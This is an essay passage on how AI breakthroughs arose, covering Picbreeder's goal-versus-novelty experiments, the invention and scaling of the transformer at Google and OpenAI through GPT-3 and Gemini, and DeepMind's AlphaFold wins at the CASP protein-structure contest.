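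Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested this observation in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They took six pictures that visitors had bred and tried to breed them again with the same software, this time with each picture as a target. A program replaced the visitor and kept whichever pictures most resembled the target, point by point. It chose from 150 pictures in each generation instead of 15, and could run for up to 30,000 generations. They ran it 20 times for each target.

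| Target picture | Generations visitors had needed | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Visitors had reached the skull after seeing about 1,100 pictures, while each automatic run evaluated up to 4.5 million and failed to produce it. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a program that selected pictures for their resemblance to a skull would not have favored them.

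Part of this contrast arises because the targets were chosen after visitors had found them. Visitors could find any striking picture, whereas the program had to find a specific one, which is much harder, like naming in advance the small lab that will have a streak. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the software bred the skull only once, but reply that its real achievement was to keep producing interesting pictures of all kinds.

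Comparing pictures point by point is also a crude way to pursue a goal, and a researcher who understands a problem can often see that an unpromising step is needed. Woolley and Stanley answer that a better measure of resemblance would have given even more reason to reject the doughnut, and that people who came to Picbreeder wanting a particular picture tended to leave frustrated. Their answer is fair for Picbreeder, where nobody knows how the steps connect, but less convincing for a field that has some theory and many past experiments to guide it.

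The argument doesn't support the lottery model either. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed destination, but they chose carefully at every step. In another experiment, Lehman and Stanley compared selection towards a goal, selection for novelty and random selection, using simulated robots in a maze full of tempting dead ends. When the program favoured robots that ended up close to the exit, it solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Picking robots at random did about as well, with 4. Favouring robots that ended up somewhere new solved it in 39. But favouring novelty worked well only when something else kept the search within bounds. When the researchers opened the outer walls, so that a robot could wander off into empty space, the search for novelty succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs.

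### Who gets the accidents

One reply to the case for luck is that accidents happen mostly to people already running the right experiments. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, quotes Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose team was surprised to find that some of its networks had learned how to learn. Given a network with memory and a series of related tasks, Botvinick said, "you can't avoid this happening". Almost any team that ran the experiment would have got the same result.

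The reply holds up well for the research findings. Grokking appeared in many of the arithmetic tables and then in other groups' networks, and gated layers worked again when others tested them. OpenAI believed that its sentiment neuron reflected a general property of large networks that predict their input. So in each case, the main uncertainty was whether anyone would run the experiment and notice the result. Noticing also took some preparation. The forgotten run would not have revealed grokking if nobody had set up automatic tests on unseen sums.

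None of these experiments needed much compute, which counts against the idea that the largest labs will have the most lucky accidents. But it doesn't show that OpenAI was unusually good at producing them. People retell the accidents that somebody recognised, and nobody has a record of the runs that other labs stopped without examining. This survivorship bias affects the argument about prepared labs as much as the stories about luck.

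Following up on a discovery can take far more resources than making it. ChatGPT ran out of graphics chips and database connections in its first weeks and was often down. OpenAI could respond because it already had a model, engineers and money. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*, an engineering manager describes how a few engineers, designers and researchers took over a room with Brockman and worked on the product like a start-up, with their own code and cluster. OpenAI focused in this way after it had already found something worth focusing on.

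The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the work of Dai and Le at Google, which had far more compute than OpenAI. Two years before the sentiment neuron, they showed that learning to predict text helps a network with other tasks. Having the result first did not ensure that Google would make the most of it.

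## Google and OpenAI, 2017 to 2026: who scaled the transformer

Two years after Dai and Le's paper, other researchers at Google made a far bigger discovery, the transformer, and again OpenAI got more out of it at first. People who think direction matters more than resources cite this case more than any other. Google had the inventors, the chips and the money, but OpenAI, a much smaller company, built GPT-3, the model that set the course of the field.

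### What a transformer does

Before 2017, the best translation programs were mostly recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each. They can't start on the tenth word until they have finished the ninth, so most of a graphics card's capacity for many calculations at once goes unused. By the end of a long sentence, the summary may also have lost much of the information from the beginning.

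A transformer processes all the words together. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the word's query with the key of every word in the sentence to score how much each one matters. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to average the values. In "The dog slept because it was tired", a trained transformer can give "dog" a large weight when it updates "it", so the numbers for "it" include information about the dog.

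This operation is called attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write it for a whole sentence at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values for all the words, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming so extreme that the network stops learning. The transformer runs this operation eight times in parallel with different tables, and stacks several such layers. The formula doesn't depend on word order, so the team added a distinctive pattern of numbers to mark each position.

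The number of steps that must run in sequence no longer grows with the length of the sentence. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, but a graphics card can make them all at once. The larger version of the transformer trained for three and a half days on eight graphics cards. It scored 41.8 on the usual scale for translation from English to French, slightly above the best earlier result of 41.3. That earlier result came from a combination of several networks and took about 50 times as much compute.

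### How eight people came to write the paper

The Japan Times (2023) traces the transformer paper to a lunchtime conversation at Google's headquarters about generating text more efficiently. The researchers experimented for five months and wrote up the results without realising how much they had found. Noam Shazeer, one of the researchers, remembers a different chance meeting. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, he says he heard a few colleagues in the hallway proposing to replace recurrent networks with attention, and answered, "Heck yeah!"

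Shazeer agreed quickly because he had been struggling with the same problem. He says a chip running a recurrent network can spend 99 per cent of its time fetching numbers from memory rather than calculating with them. He had also wasted much of his first few years in the field on methods that were too slow on real chips to work.

A note in the paper lists each person's contribution. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed dropping recurrent networks and started the effort. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Shazeer contributed the scaled form of attention and the idea of running several copies of it in parallel. Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants", and Llion Jones wrote the first version of the code. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, a student from the University of Toronto, then replaced that code with software that greatly sped up the work.

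Shazeer joined the project by chance, but a large lab can expect such chances fairly often because so many specialists work near each other. Other researchers were also close to the idea. They had used attention for several years, though nearly always as an addition to a recurrent network. DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S addressed the same bottleneck by using convolutional networks to avoid processing text word by word, and ConvS2S came out only a month before the transformer. If Google hadn't developed the transformer, somebody else probably would have within a few years.

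The team needed very little compute for its final runs. Google mainly provided colleagues and the freedom to spend months on an idea no manager had asked for.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

At OpenAI, Alec Radford, who had led the work on the sentiment neuron, soon took up the transformer. GPT-1 appeared in June 2018, a year after Google's paper. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Salimans, Sutskever and colleagues, describes how they trained a transformer in the two stages that Dai and Le had proposed, first on unlabelled text and then on labelled examples of each task. OpenAI's announcement gave a reason to expect more from this method, which is that nobody has to label the text for the first stage, so the amount of training can grow with the supply of chips and raw data.

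The compute used in large training runs is usually measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at a million billion a second. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) calculated the compute of several earlier models in this unit.

| Model | Lab and date | Authors | Parameters (billions) | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
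|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, larger version | Google, June 2017 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-1 | OpenAI, June 2018 | 4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| BERT-Large | Google, October 2018 | 4 | 0.3 | 6 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, February 2019 | 6 | 1.5 | not published |
| T5-11B | Google, October 2019 | 9 | 11 | 382 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 31 | 175 | 3,640 |

Google did not trail OpenAI until GPT-3. BERT, which learned by filling in missing words, used about six times as much compute as GPT-1. T5, a model for many language tasks that Shazeer co-authored, was the largest of its kind when it came out. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated cost about $43,000, according to Willison (2026). So the upset, if it was one, was mainly the tenfold jump from T5 to GPT-3.

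GPT-3's main novelty was how people could use it. Earlier models needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for every new task. With GPT-3, a user could put a few examples in the prompt and the model would continue the pattern without further training. It got 71 per cent of a set of trivia questions right this way. After training for the task, Google's T5 got 50 per cent and an improved version got 61 per cent. GPT-3 did worse than the improved T5 on two other sets of questions.

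Many researchers were unimpressed, and some had already concluded that the gains from scaling were running out. Brown and colleagues quote critics who noted that doubling model size had brought only a small gain on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The critics wrote that "continuing to expand hardware and data sizes by orders of magnitude" was the wrong path. GPT-3 raised the record on that test from 68 to 86 per cent.

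OpenAI had some evidence to guide its bet on GPT-3. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and they used the curve to plan the project. The team also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, which together took only 14 per cent as much compute as the full model. But OpenAI could afford to train the full model only once, so the team could not retrain it after a programming error left some test questions in the training data.

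But the curve predicted only the error, not which abilities would emerge as it fell. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had followed scaling research closely, had expected the gains to become hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. He knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, where the new abilities would appear. GPT-3's success was therefore partly luck, though OpenAI had worked hard to improve its chances.

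A shortage of compute doesn't explain why Google didn't reach GPT-3's scale first. As Gwern points out, OpenAI's 2018 *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute. Google's subsidiary had therefore used half as much compute as GPT-3 took, more than two years earlier. The comparison is a little generous to Google, because much of AlphaGo Zero's compute went on practice games that separate chips could play independently, whereas the chips that trained GPT-3 had to exchange data constantly. But Google also had closely linked chips, which it had used to train T5.

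### Twenty colleagues and one large run

David Luan joined OpenAI as roughly its thirtieth employee, ran its engineering and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, then spent about a year leading Google's work on large language models. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast, he describes a "Brain Credit Marketplace" at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab in California. Each researcher received credits to exchange for chips, at a rate that depended on supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to train a very large model had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work.

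Luan says that OpenAI took the opposite approach to Google partly because it needed an identity, since researchers had little reason to join a smaller copy of Google Brain. So its managers chose a few large scientific goals and pursued them whether or not the methods were new. When he and Radford wrote up GPT-2, they described the model in about a paragraph because it was an ordinary transformer. Both expected established researchers to complain that the paper had no novelty. Luan saw his job as moving people and chips to whatever was working and closing down what wasn't, and he says nobody at Google was doing that.

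Luan had expected OpenAI to lose to Google. While GPT-3 was in training, he woke up every day worried that Shazeer, who wanted to build a model with a trillion parameters, would succeed first. He thinks that if Google had given Shazeer half of its chips, "they would have destroyed us". He says OpenAI won "simply because we took big swings and we focused".

A rough calculation shows why sharing out the chips could matter so much. Gwern gives the GPT-3 paper's curve as

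prediction error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3's 3,640 the formula gives an error of 1.73. A researcher with a twentieth of that compute would get 2.00, about what OpenAI could expect of a model somewhere between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Twenty such models don't add up to one GPT-3. In the lottery model twenty small experiments are always better than one, because each is a separate ticket. That assumption fails for a result that appears only in a large run, and a lab that splits its chips evenly may then hold no ticket at all.

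The same loose organisation had served Google well in 2017. Eight people could develop the transformer in a few months with eight graphics cards because nobody had to approve it as a company-wide bet. Luan accepts this. He describes 2012 to 2017 as a time when "you and your three best friends" could write a paper that changed the world, and says most labs failed to notice when that time ended. So neither way of running a lab was better in general, but OpenAI's suited the kind of result that mattered next.

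There are reasons to discount Luan's story. He had founded Adept, a start-up that built AI agents for office work and raised over $400 million, in 2022, and he told the podcast that companies like his would beat OpenAI the way OpenAI had beaten Google. Three months later Amazon hired him and many of his colleagues. The story also makes his former job at OpenAI look good. He worked at Google after GPT-3 was finished, mostly in 2021, so he saw the credit market when Google was already building far larger models. His claim that the market had stopped people from building GPT-3 in 2019 is therefore an inference.

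Shazeer's own remarks support part of it. Speaking to The Batch while still at Google, he put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $1 million and said the cost of running such a model didn't sound "very expensive to me". He also saw no end to the gains from larger models. Gwern's estimate for the training run was higher, about $5 million, but either sum was tiny for Google. Shazeer was one of the company's best-known engineers, but he lacked the authority to commit the chips.

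### Did the rivals lack conviction?

Gwern gave a different explanation in 2020. He wrote that OpenAI's rivals had the hardware, budgets and people, but lacked "the courage of their convictions". In his account, Google Brain was too practical to pay for a giant model without a product in mind. DeepMind believed it had to find the right algorithms one at a time, roughly like rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module, and would spend heavily on scale only after finding each one. OpenAI was betting that simple methods would keep improving as they were scaled up.

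He also noticed that OpenAI gave up less by making the bet than DeepMind would have, because OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly argued that having less compute than some rivals kept the company "small and focused". If they are right, OpenAI's focus was partly a result of its position, because a small lab gains more from a risky bet than a leader does.

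OpenAI had no secret knowledge to justify its confidence. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen says the Chinese company Baidu had published similar curves in 2017, but few people paid attention. He blames a widespread belief that clever algorithms matter more than compute. He thinks research papers encourage this belief by presenting results as products of insight and leaving out the trial and error.

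One critic told Gwern in 2020 that other companies would have scaled their models anyway. The critic said that models had been growing without OpenAI, that Nvidia had trained one with 8 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and that companies would build bigger ones as soon as they could see a profit. On this view, OpenAI's conviction had given it a lead of a few years at best, but Gwern answered that a few years decide who gets there first.

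The model sizes listed in the GPT-3 paper support the critic's view. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to Microsoft's Turing-NLG in February 2020, the largest published transformer language model grew from 1.5 to 17 billion parameters. At that pace, another lab would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in early 2021, less than a year after OpenAI did. That date is probably too early, because GPT-2 had encouraged other labs to build larger models, and each further tenfold increase costs more and is harder to get approved.

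A month after GPT-3, Google published GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters that used only a small part of them for each word. Gwern dismissed it as something Google built in the hope of using it in Google Translate. Designs of this kind later became standard in the largest models, so Google's engineers may have been right about the design but slow to see how broadly it could be used.

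The dates of the models that followed GPT-3 are evidence against the strongest form of Gwern's claim. On 26 October 2020 he counted 152 days since GPT-3 and found that nobody had published anything close to it. Within weeks DeepMind was training Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used about twice GPT-3's compute. It finished the run that December but published nothing about it for a year. Google announced LaMDA, a model for conversation, in May 2021, and in April 2022 it published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times GPT-3's compute. Gopher's training began about six months after GPT-3 was published, but an outsider judging by publications would have seen a gap of a year and a half.

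All three models came after GPT-3, so this evidence doesn't settle what Google would have done without it. A lab that starts a large run six months after a rival's success clearly had the means but had not used them before. The record fits a modest version of the conviction argument, in which belief in scaling gave OpenAI a lead of perhaps one or two years, but not the claim that rivals were too stubborn to follow.

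DeepMind then corrected OpenAI's approach to scaling. Following its own early curves, OpenAI had trained a very large model on relatively little text, 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for 175 billion parameters. In March 2022 DeepMind showed that a smaller model trained on more text does better for the same compute. Its Chinchilla model beat its earlier model Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. OpenAI had been right to scale up but wrong about how much text to use, an error that fits a bet better than foresight.

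By May 2022, Google had come to believe in scaling. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that month, Branwen listed DeepMind and Google Brain among the labs putting scaling first, and complained that people who had scoffed at GPT-3 now called its success obvious.

### Musk's forecast and Microsoft's money

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had been sure that focus would not be enough. In February 2018 he told its leaders that OpenAI could hope to compete with Google only by joining Tesla, his car company, and that even then the chance was small. He left the board that month. In December he wrote that OpenAI had zero chance of mattering next to Google and DeepMind without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He said that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. OpenAI published these emails in 2024, after Musk sued the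 company.

Musk stood to gain from the Tesla plan, and his December email was a poor forecast. OpenAI released GPT-2 two months later and GPT-3 fifteen months after that, and GPT-3's training run cost a few million dollars. But he was right that OpenAI could not go on as it was. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft supplied.

Luan flew to Seattle with Altman and OpenAI's finance chief for the last meeting before Microsoft decided. They were there to present OpenAI's plans to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and two senior colleagues. Luan also had to demonstrate a new, slightly larger version of GPT-2, finished only a day or two earlier. The executives could type in anything, and he had lain awake wondering what the model would output.

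A small team with $43,000 of rented chips built a model impressive enough to help win $1 billion, which then paid for the next model. Focus thus helped OpenAI get the compute it needed to test its central idea. Luan credits the victory to focus, but he also said on the same podcast that "this era of AI is really a story of compute". OpenAI's spending did later reach Musk's figure of billions a year. By 2024 it was spending about $5 billion a year on research compute alone.

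Counting GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 as three separate wins for OpenAI would overstate the evidence, because all three came from one decision to keep enlarging the same kind of model, and each success won support for the next attempt. But the company could have stopped after GPT-1 or GPT-2, and its managers had new results to consider each time. The series is therefore stronger evidence than one correct guess, but much weaker than three independent ones.

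### How Google recovered

In the same May 2022 essay, Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly, and he later called this his most important mistake. The prediction fit Google at the time, which had LaMDA and PaLM but offered neither as a product the public could talk to. Shazeer had left in 2021, after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded Character.AI. By 2023 all eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google. Most of them started companies. NVIDIA reunited a group of them on stage in 2024, where Gomez said he hoped something better would replace the transformer.

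ChatGPT's success in the winter of 2022 alarmed Google's managers, who declared a "code red". At the time, Google had two labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, training separate giant models. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, merged them into Google DeepMind under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. The new lab focused mainly on one family of models, Gemini, and released the first version in December 2023. The Gemini technical report listed more than a thousand contributors, compared with 8 for the transformer paper and 31 for the GPT-3 paper.

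Google caught up gradually. When Adept promoted its own model for text and images in January 2024, it ranked the model third in the world, behind models from OpenAI and Google, so at least one competitor saw Google as level with the leader or close to it. After Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Altman declared a code red of his own. At the end of 2026 Google's Gemini 4 is among the strongest public models, along with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, although the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November.

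Compute alone cannot explain Google's recovery, because Google had more of it than OpenAI both when it fell behind and when it caught up. But compute does help explain why Google's change of course worked. A company that had to rent all its chips would have needed a backer like Microsoft before it could train a rival to GPT-4.

The merger fits the timing better. It ended the duplication and gave somebody the power that Luan says was missing, to tell hundreds of researchers which model came first. But Google had learned to build very large models a year before the merger, as PaLM and Chinchilla showed in the spring of 2022. The main change in 2023 was that managers, responding to ChatGPT, gave priority to a single model and to getting it into products. If the alarm over ChatGPT caused both the merger and the new priorities, nobody can say how much the merger added.

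Google learned from OpenAI what was worth doing, but copying OpenAI's methods probably explains little of how Google caught up. OpenAI stopped publishing the details of its models with GPT-4, and much of what Google needed was its own work. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote after the Second World War that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Wiener thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already halfway to finding it. Google learned from GPT-3 that scaling worked, and from ChatGPT that there was demand for chatbots. Anyone could learn this on the day of release, which helps explain why the lead OpenAI gained through conviction did not last.

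In August 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought back Shazeer, who became one of the technical leaders of Gemini. Shazeer estimated that the training run he lacked the authority to order in 2020 would have cost about $1 million.

Luan claimed that Google would have destroyed OpenAI if it had pooled its chips behind one project. Google did pool them, three years late, and caught up with OpenAI. But by then OpenAI had billions of dollars and hundreds of millions of users, so this is only a partial test of the claim and weak evidence of what would have happened in 2019.

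The new focus also had a drawback. In 2022 DeepMind had built Gato, a single model that could play video games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. According to Branwen, the order to build a competitor to ChatGPT ended that line of research, and similar projects have begun to appear only recently, possibly including Google's Gemini models for robots. Gato might not have produced anything useful, but it was an odd project that no one had ordered, as the transformer had been in 2017.

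## AlphaFold: a focused team inside a rich company

While Google Brain divided its chips among individual researchers, DeepMind, which had the same parent company, kept one team for four years on a single scientific problem, predicting the shapes of proteins. The success of the team's program, AlphaFold, allows an unusually clean comparison of organisations, because DeepMind competed with about a hundred other groups on the same questions and independent assessors scored the answers.

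### A contest with hidden answers

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, for many proteins at once, but measuring a single protein's shape takes months or years of laboratory work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of known sequences in the billions and the number of different proteins with a known shape at around 100,000. Researchers had been trying for more than 50 years to calculate the shape from the sequence.

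Researchers who predict protein shapes have tested their methods every two years since 1994 in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured, or are about to measure, but have not made public. Each group receives only the sequences and usually has three weeks to submit predictions. In 2018 the assessors did not know who had made each prediction, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The organisers publish every entry, including the failures, so survivorship bias is much less of a problem here than in most stories about AI labs.

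The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the chain that a prediction puts in the right place. Random predictions score between 20 and 30. A prediction that scores above about 50 usually has the overall fold right, and one that scores above 90 is about as good as a laboratory measurement.

For about ten years, the best scores on the hardest proteins barely rose, until academic groups made a large gain in 2016. *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (Smith, 2020) puts the best score at around 40 in 2016 and a little under 60 in 2018, when DeepMind first competed. In 2020, DeepMind scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 on all of them.

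| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Research groups in the contest | 98 | 97 |
| Assessors' points for DeepMind | 68.3 | 244.0 |
| Assessors' points for the runner-up | 48.2 | 90.8 |
| Authors of DeepMind's main paper | 19 | 34 |
| Chips for one training run | 8 graphics chips, 5 days | 128 cores of Google's chips, 11 days |

The assessors gave points for beating the average entry and used a different formula each year, so only the gap between first and second place means much. The 2018 points also leave out the easier proteins.

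DeepMind's first win was clear but not overwhelming. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlphaFold predicted a good structure for 24 of the 43 hardest pieces of protein, while the runner-up did so for 14. On easier proteins, where a program can start from the known shape of a close relative, AlphaFold came fourth when only each group's first guess was counted.

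The second win was by a very wide margin. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, while the runner-up's was 2.8. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, their report on the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) found only four proteins on which another group did better.

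Neither training run was large, and the second was probably comparable to GPT-2's. But the experiments that came before probably used far more compute, and neither paper gives a total for them.

### The first AlphaFold

The 2018 program relied on an idea that academic groups had been developing for about seven years. Different species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other. A program can therefore line up many versions of a protein, find the positions that change together and infer that they are close. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's academic group used a convolutional network, the type that had won the ImageNet contest, to turn these patterns into a map of which amino acids touch.

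DeepMind's network instead estimated the distance between each pair of amino acids, giving a probability for each of 64 distance ranges. The program combined these probabilities into a measure of how badly a proposed shape fitted the estimates, then adjusted the chain little by little to improve the fit. Only weeks before the 2018 results, Xu had published a method that also predicted distances. Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who competed that year with his own program, thinks the two groups reached the idea independently. But Xu's method kept only the most likely distance for each pair and discarded the other probabilities.

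AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, adds that DeepMind's researchers began with a much more complicated way of assembling a protein's shape, but switched halfway through the contest when they discovered that simple adjustment was enough. He credits about half of AlphaFold's improvement to a few simple ideas and half to the engineering of the network. But he doubts the team would have found those ideas without the people and compute to test and discard alternatives quickly.

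The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, had cruder predictions than Xu's but a much better program for assembling the shape. AlQuraishi thinks the two groups together knew enough that they might have rivalled AlphaFold. But they were competitors and worked largely in secret.

### Starting again

After 2018 the team could have kept improving a winning program. Instead it built what Jumper and colleagues call "a completely different model".

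The first AlphaFold reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs, estimated distances from those, and then ran a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted the distances. Each step could lose information, and the estimated distances could contradict one another. AlphaFold 2 goes from the sequences to the positions of the atoms in one network, so training can adjust every part of the network to reduce errors in the final shape. The network keeps one table for the related sequences and another for pairs of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. It replaces convolution with attention, the central operation of the transformer. When it updates its estimate for a pair, it also considers third amino acids, because the distances between any three points must form a triangle. The last stage places the amino acids in space, and the network then runs again on its own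 output to refine the result.

When the team removed AlphaFold 2's components one at a time, it found that many of them contributed to the improvement and that no single one explained it. That fits poorly with the lottery model, in which a breakthrough is one successful experiment. AlphaFold 2 looks more like a long series of modest successes that had to work together, and these are much easier to combine when one team owns them all.

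The team worked the same way during the contest. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a weekly rota in which one researcher ran the program and checked each prediction, along with a daily automatic test of the whole system. Whenever a prediction looked wrong, the team sought both a quick workaround and a permanent fix. Part of the predicted structure of one protein, which was 2,180 amino acids long, came out almost unfolded, apparently because the network had trained on pieces of only 256 amino acids. The researchers patched that prediction by hand. They then solved the problem by training the network further on pieces of 384, and used the new version for later proteins.

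Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, says in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that the AlphaFold project began "roughly the day after" his team returned from Seoul. DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol there in March 2016. The timing was good, because Xu's work that year was the first to show that deep networks could substantially improve protein prediction. It is hard to say whether DeepMind saw this coming or was lucky.

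The choice of problem was less risky. Hassabis has said that DeepMind likes well-defined problems with clear measures of success, and CASP provided an official ranking every two years. AlphaFold is a counterexample to Stanley and Lehman's case against ambitious goals, but its problem was well suited to pursuing a goal directly, because a better CASP score usually meant that a method was closer to the goal.

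### What other people supplied

AlphaFold 2 learned protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that laboratories around the world had filled over decades. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) describes AlphaFold as built on decades of experimental work and earlier statistical methods. AlphaFold depended on the collection as much as AlexNet had depended on Fei-Fei Li's pictures. But every rival could download the same files, so the data don't explain why DeepMind won.

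DeepMind also used a very large collection of protein sequences made for the project, but it released the collection, and several other teams in the contest used it. Removing it from AlphaFold 2's searches lowered the score by only 0.4 points. Removing a second public collection as well lowered the score by 6.1 points, still far less than DeepMind's lead.

The academic methods were public too. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that DeepMind's 2018 program came directly from ideas that CASP's participants had pioneered, but that its 2020 program added important new ones. David Jones of University College London, who had helped develop the academic methods, co-wrote the first AlphaFold paper, so DeepMind was not entirely an outsider to the problem.

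### Why the experts lost

AlQuraishi called the 2018 result an "indictment of academic science". By his count, about ten people at DeepMind had beaten dozens of groups. Together, those groups had researchers numbering in the low hundreds, many of whom had worked on the problem for years.

If each contest had been a lottery with one ticket per researcher and 200 academics taking part, DeepMind's ten people would have had about a 1 in 21 chance of winning in 2018. The second paper's 34 authors would have had about a 1 in 7 chance in 2020, and DeepMind's chance of winning both rounds would have been about 1 in 145. The two wins are also more independent of each other than GPT-2 and GPT-3 were, because the team rebuilt the program in between. But DeepMind's researchers probably had more compute each, and they began the second round with what they had learned in the first.

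AlQuraishi blames secrecy for much of the academics' failure. Groups kept their results to themselves until each contest ended, so useful ideas spread only once every two years and many groups solved the same problems separately. The field therefore had fewer chances at a breakthrough than its size suggests. DeepMind's researchers could share results with one another all the time.

He also says that university labs rarely employ well-paid software engineers, although much of AlphaFold's success came from training networks on large systems. His second essay, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), adds that students and junior researchers leave just as they become experienced, and that academics need personal credit to advance. At DeepMind, 18 people shared first authorship of the summary the team submitted to the contest. He calls this way of working "fast and focused", but considers it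 less important than the talent and dedication of the people involved. He thinks a different team, even inside DeepMind, would probably have got a different result.

The contest's organisers largely agree with him about fragmentation. They write that the other participants together probably had far more people and compute than DeepMind but split them among competing groups, which the American funding system encourages. They also think DeepMind's resources mattered more than the story of a tiny team suggests. DeepMind had unmatched expertise in deep learning and more people than a typical academic group, though the organisers consider it unclear whether it used more compute than such a group could get.

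AlQuraishi's own work supports both explanations. His 2018 program used one network to predict a protein's shape directly from its sequence, as AlphaFold 2 later did, but it used much less information about related proteins and performed badly. He then spent two years on networks that work directly with three-dimensional shapes, another part of AlphaFold 2, and says the compute they needed slowed him down. Academic groups had many of the pieces, but none had the people and computers to combine them. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that concentrated resources can beat a larger total spread across rival groups, but weak evidence that focus can make up for a lack of resources.

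AlQuraishi was harsher about the drug companies, which had hundreds of thousands of employees and an obvious interest in proteins. He accused them of neglecting basic research and letting an outsider embarrass them. But they had hardly competed, so they aren't an example of large organisations trying and failing. They may also have had sound commercial reasons for holding back. In 2020 he conceded that accurate predictions probably wouldn't change drug discovery in the short term, because most of the cost comes at later stages.

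Focus also had drawbacks. AlQuraishi thinks that many labs working more slowly would have published more ideas, some of them useful for other problems, whereas DeepMind published one polished result. He also thinks DeepMind's approach is better for answering questions than for finding them. He predicted that the company would eventually run short of well-defined problems and split its people among smaller projects. The Next Web reports that DeepMind has done something similar, dispersing the AlphaFold team and building general systems on Gemini to assist scientists instead of giving each great problem its own team. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, has left for Anthropic.

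### How soon others caught up

By the 2020 contest, other groups had clearly passed the first AlphaFold, and automatic prediction services, some of them open to the public, were about as accurate as it was. DeepMind had explained the method at the 2018 conference but took more than a year to publish the full details and did not release all the code.

Copying AlphaFold 2 was harder, because DeepMind at first said much less about it. AlQuaraishi complained that its talk in late 2020 "barely resembled a methods talk". But he listed the main ingredients within about a week, and the paper of July 2021 largely confirmed his list. David Baker's group, the runner-up in 2020, built a program called RoseTTAFold without waiting for the paper. The contest's organisers describe it as similar in accuracy to AlphaFold 2, while Epoch AI called it only fairly close. Epoch AI put the time needed at seven months.

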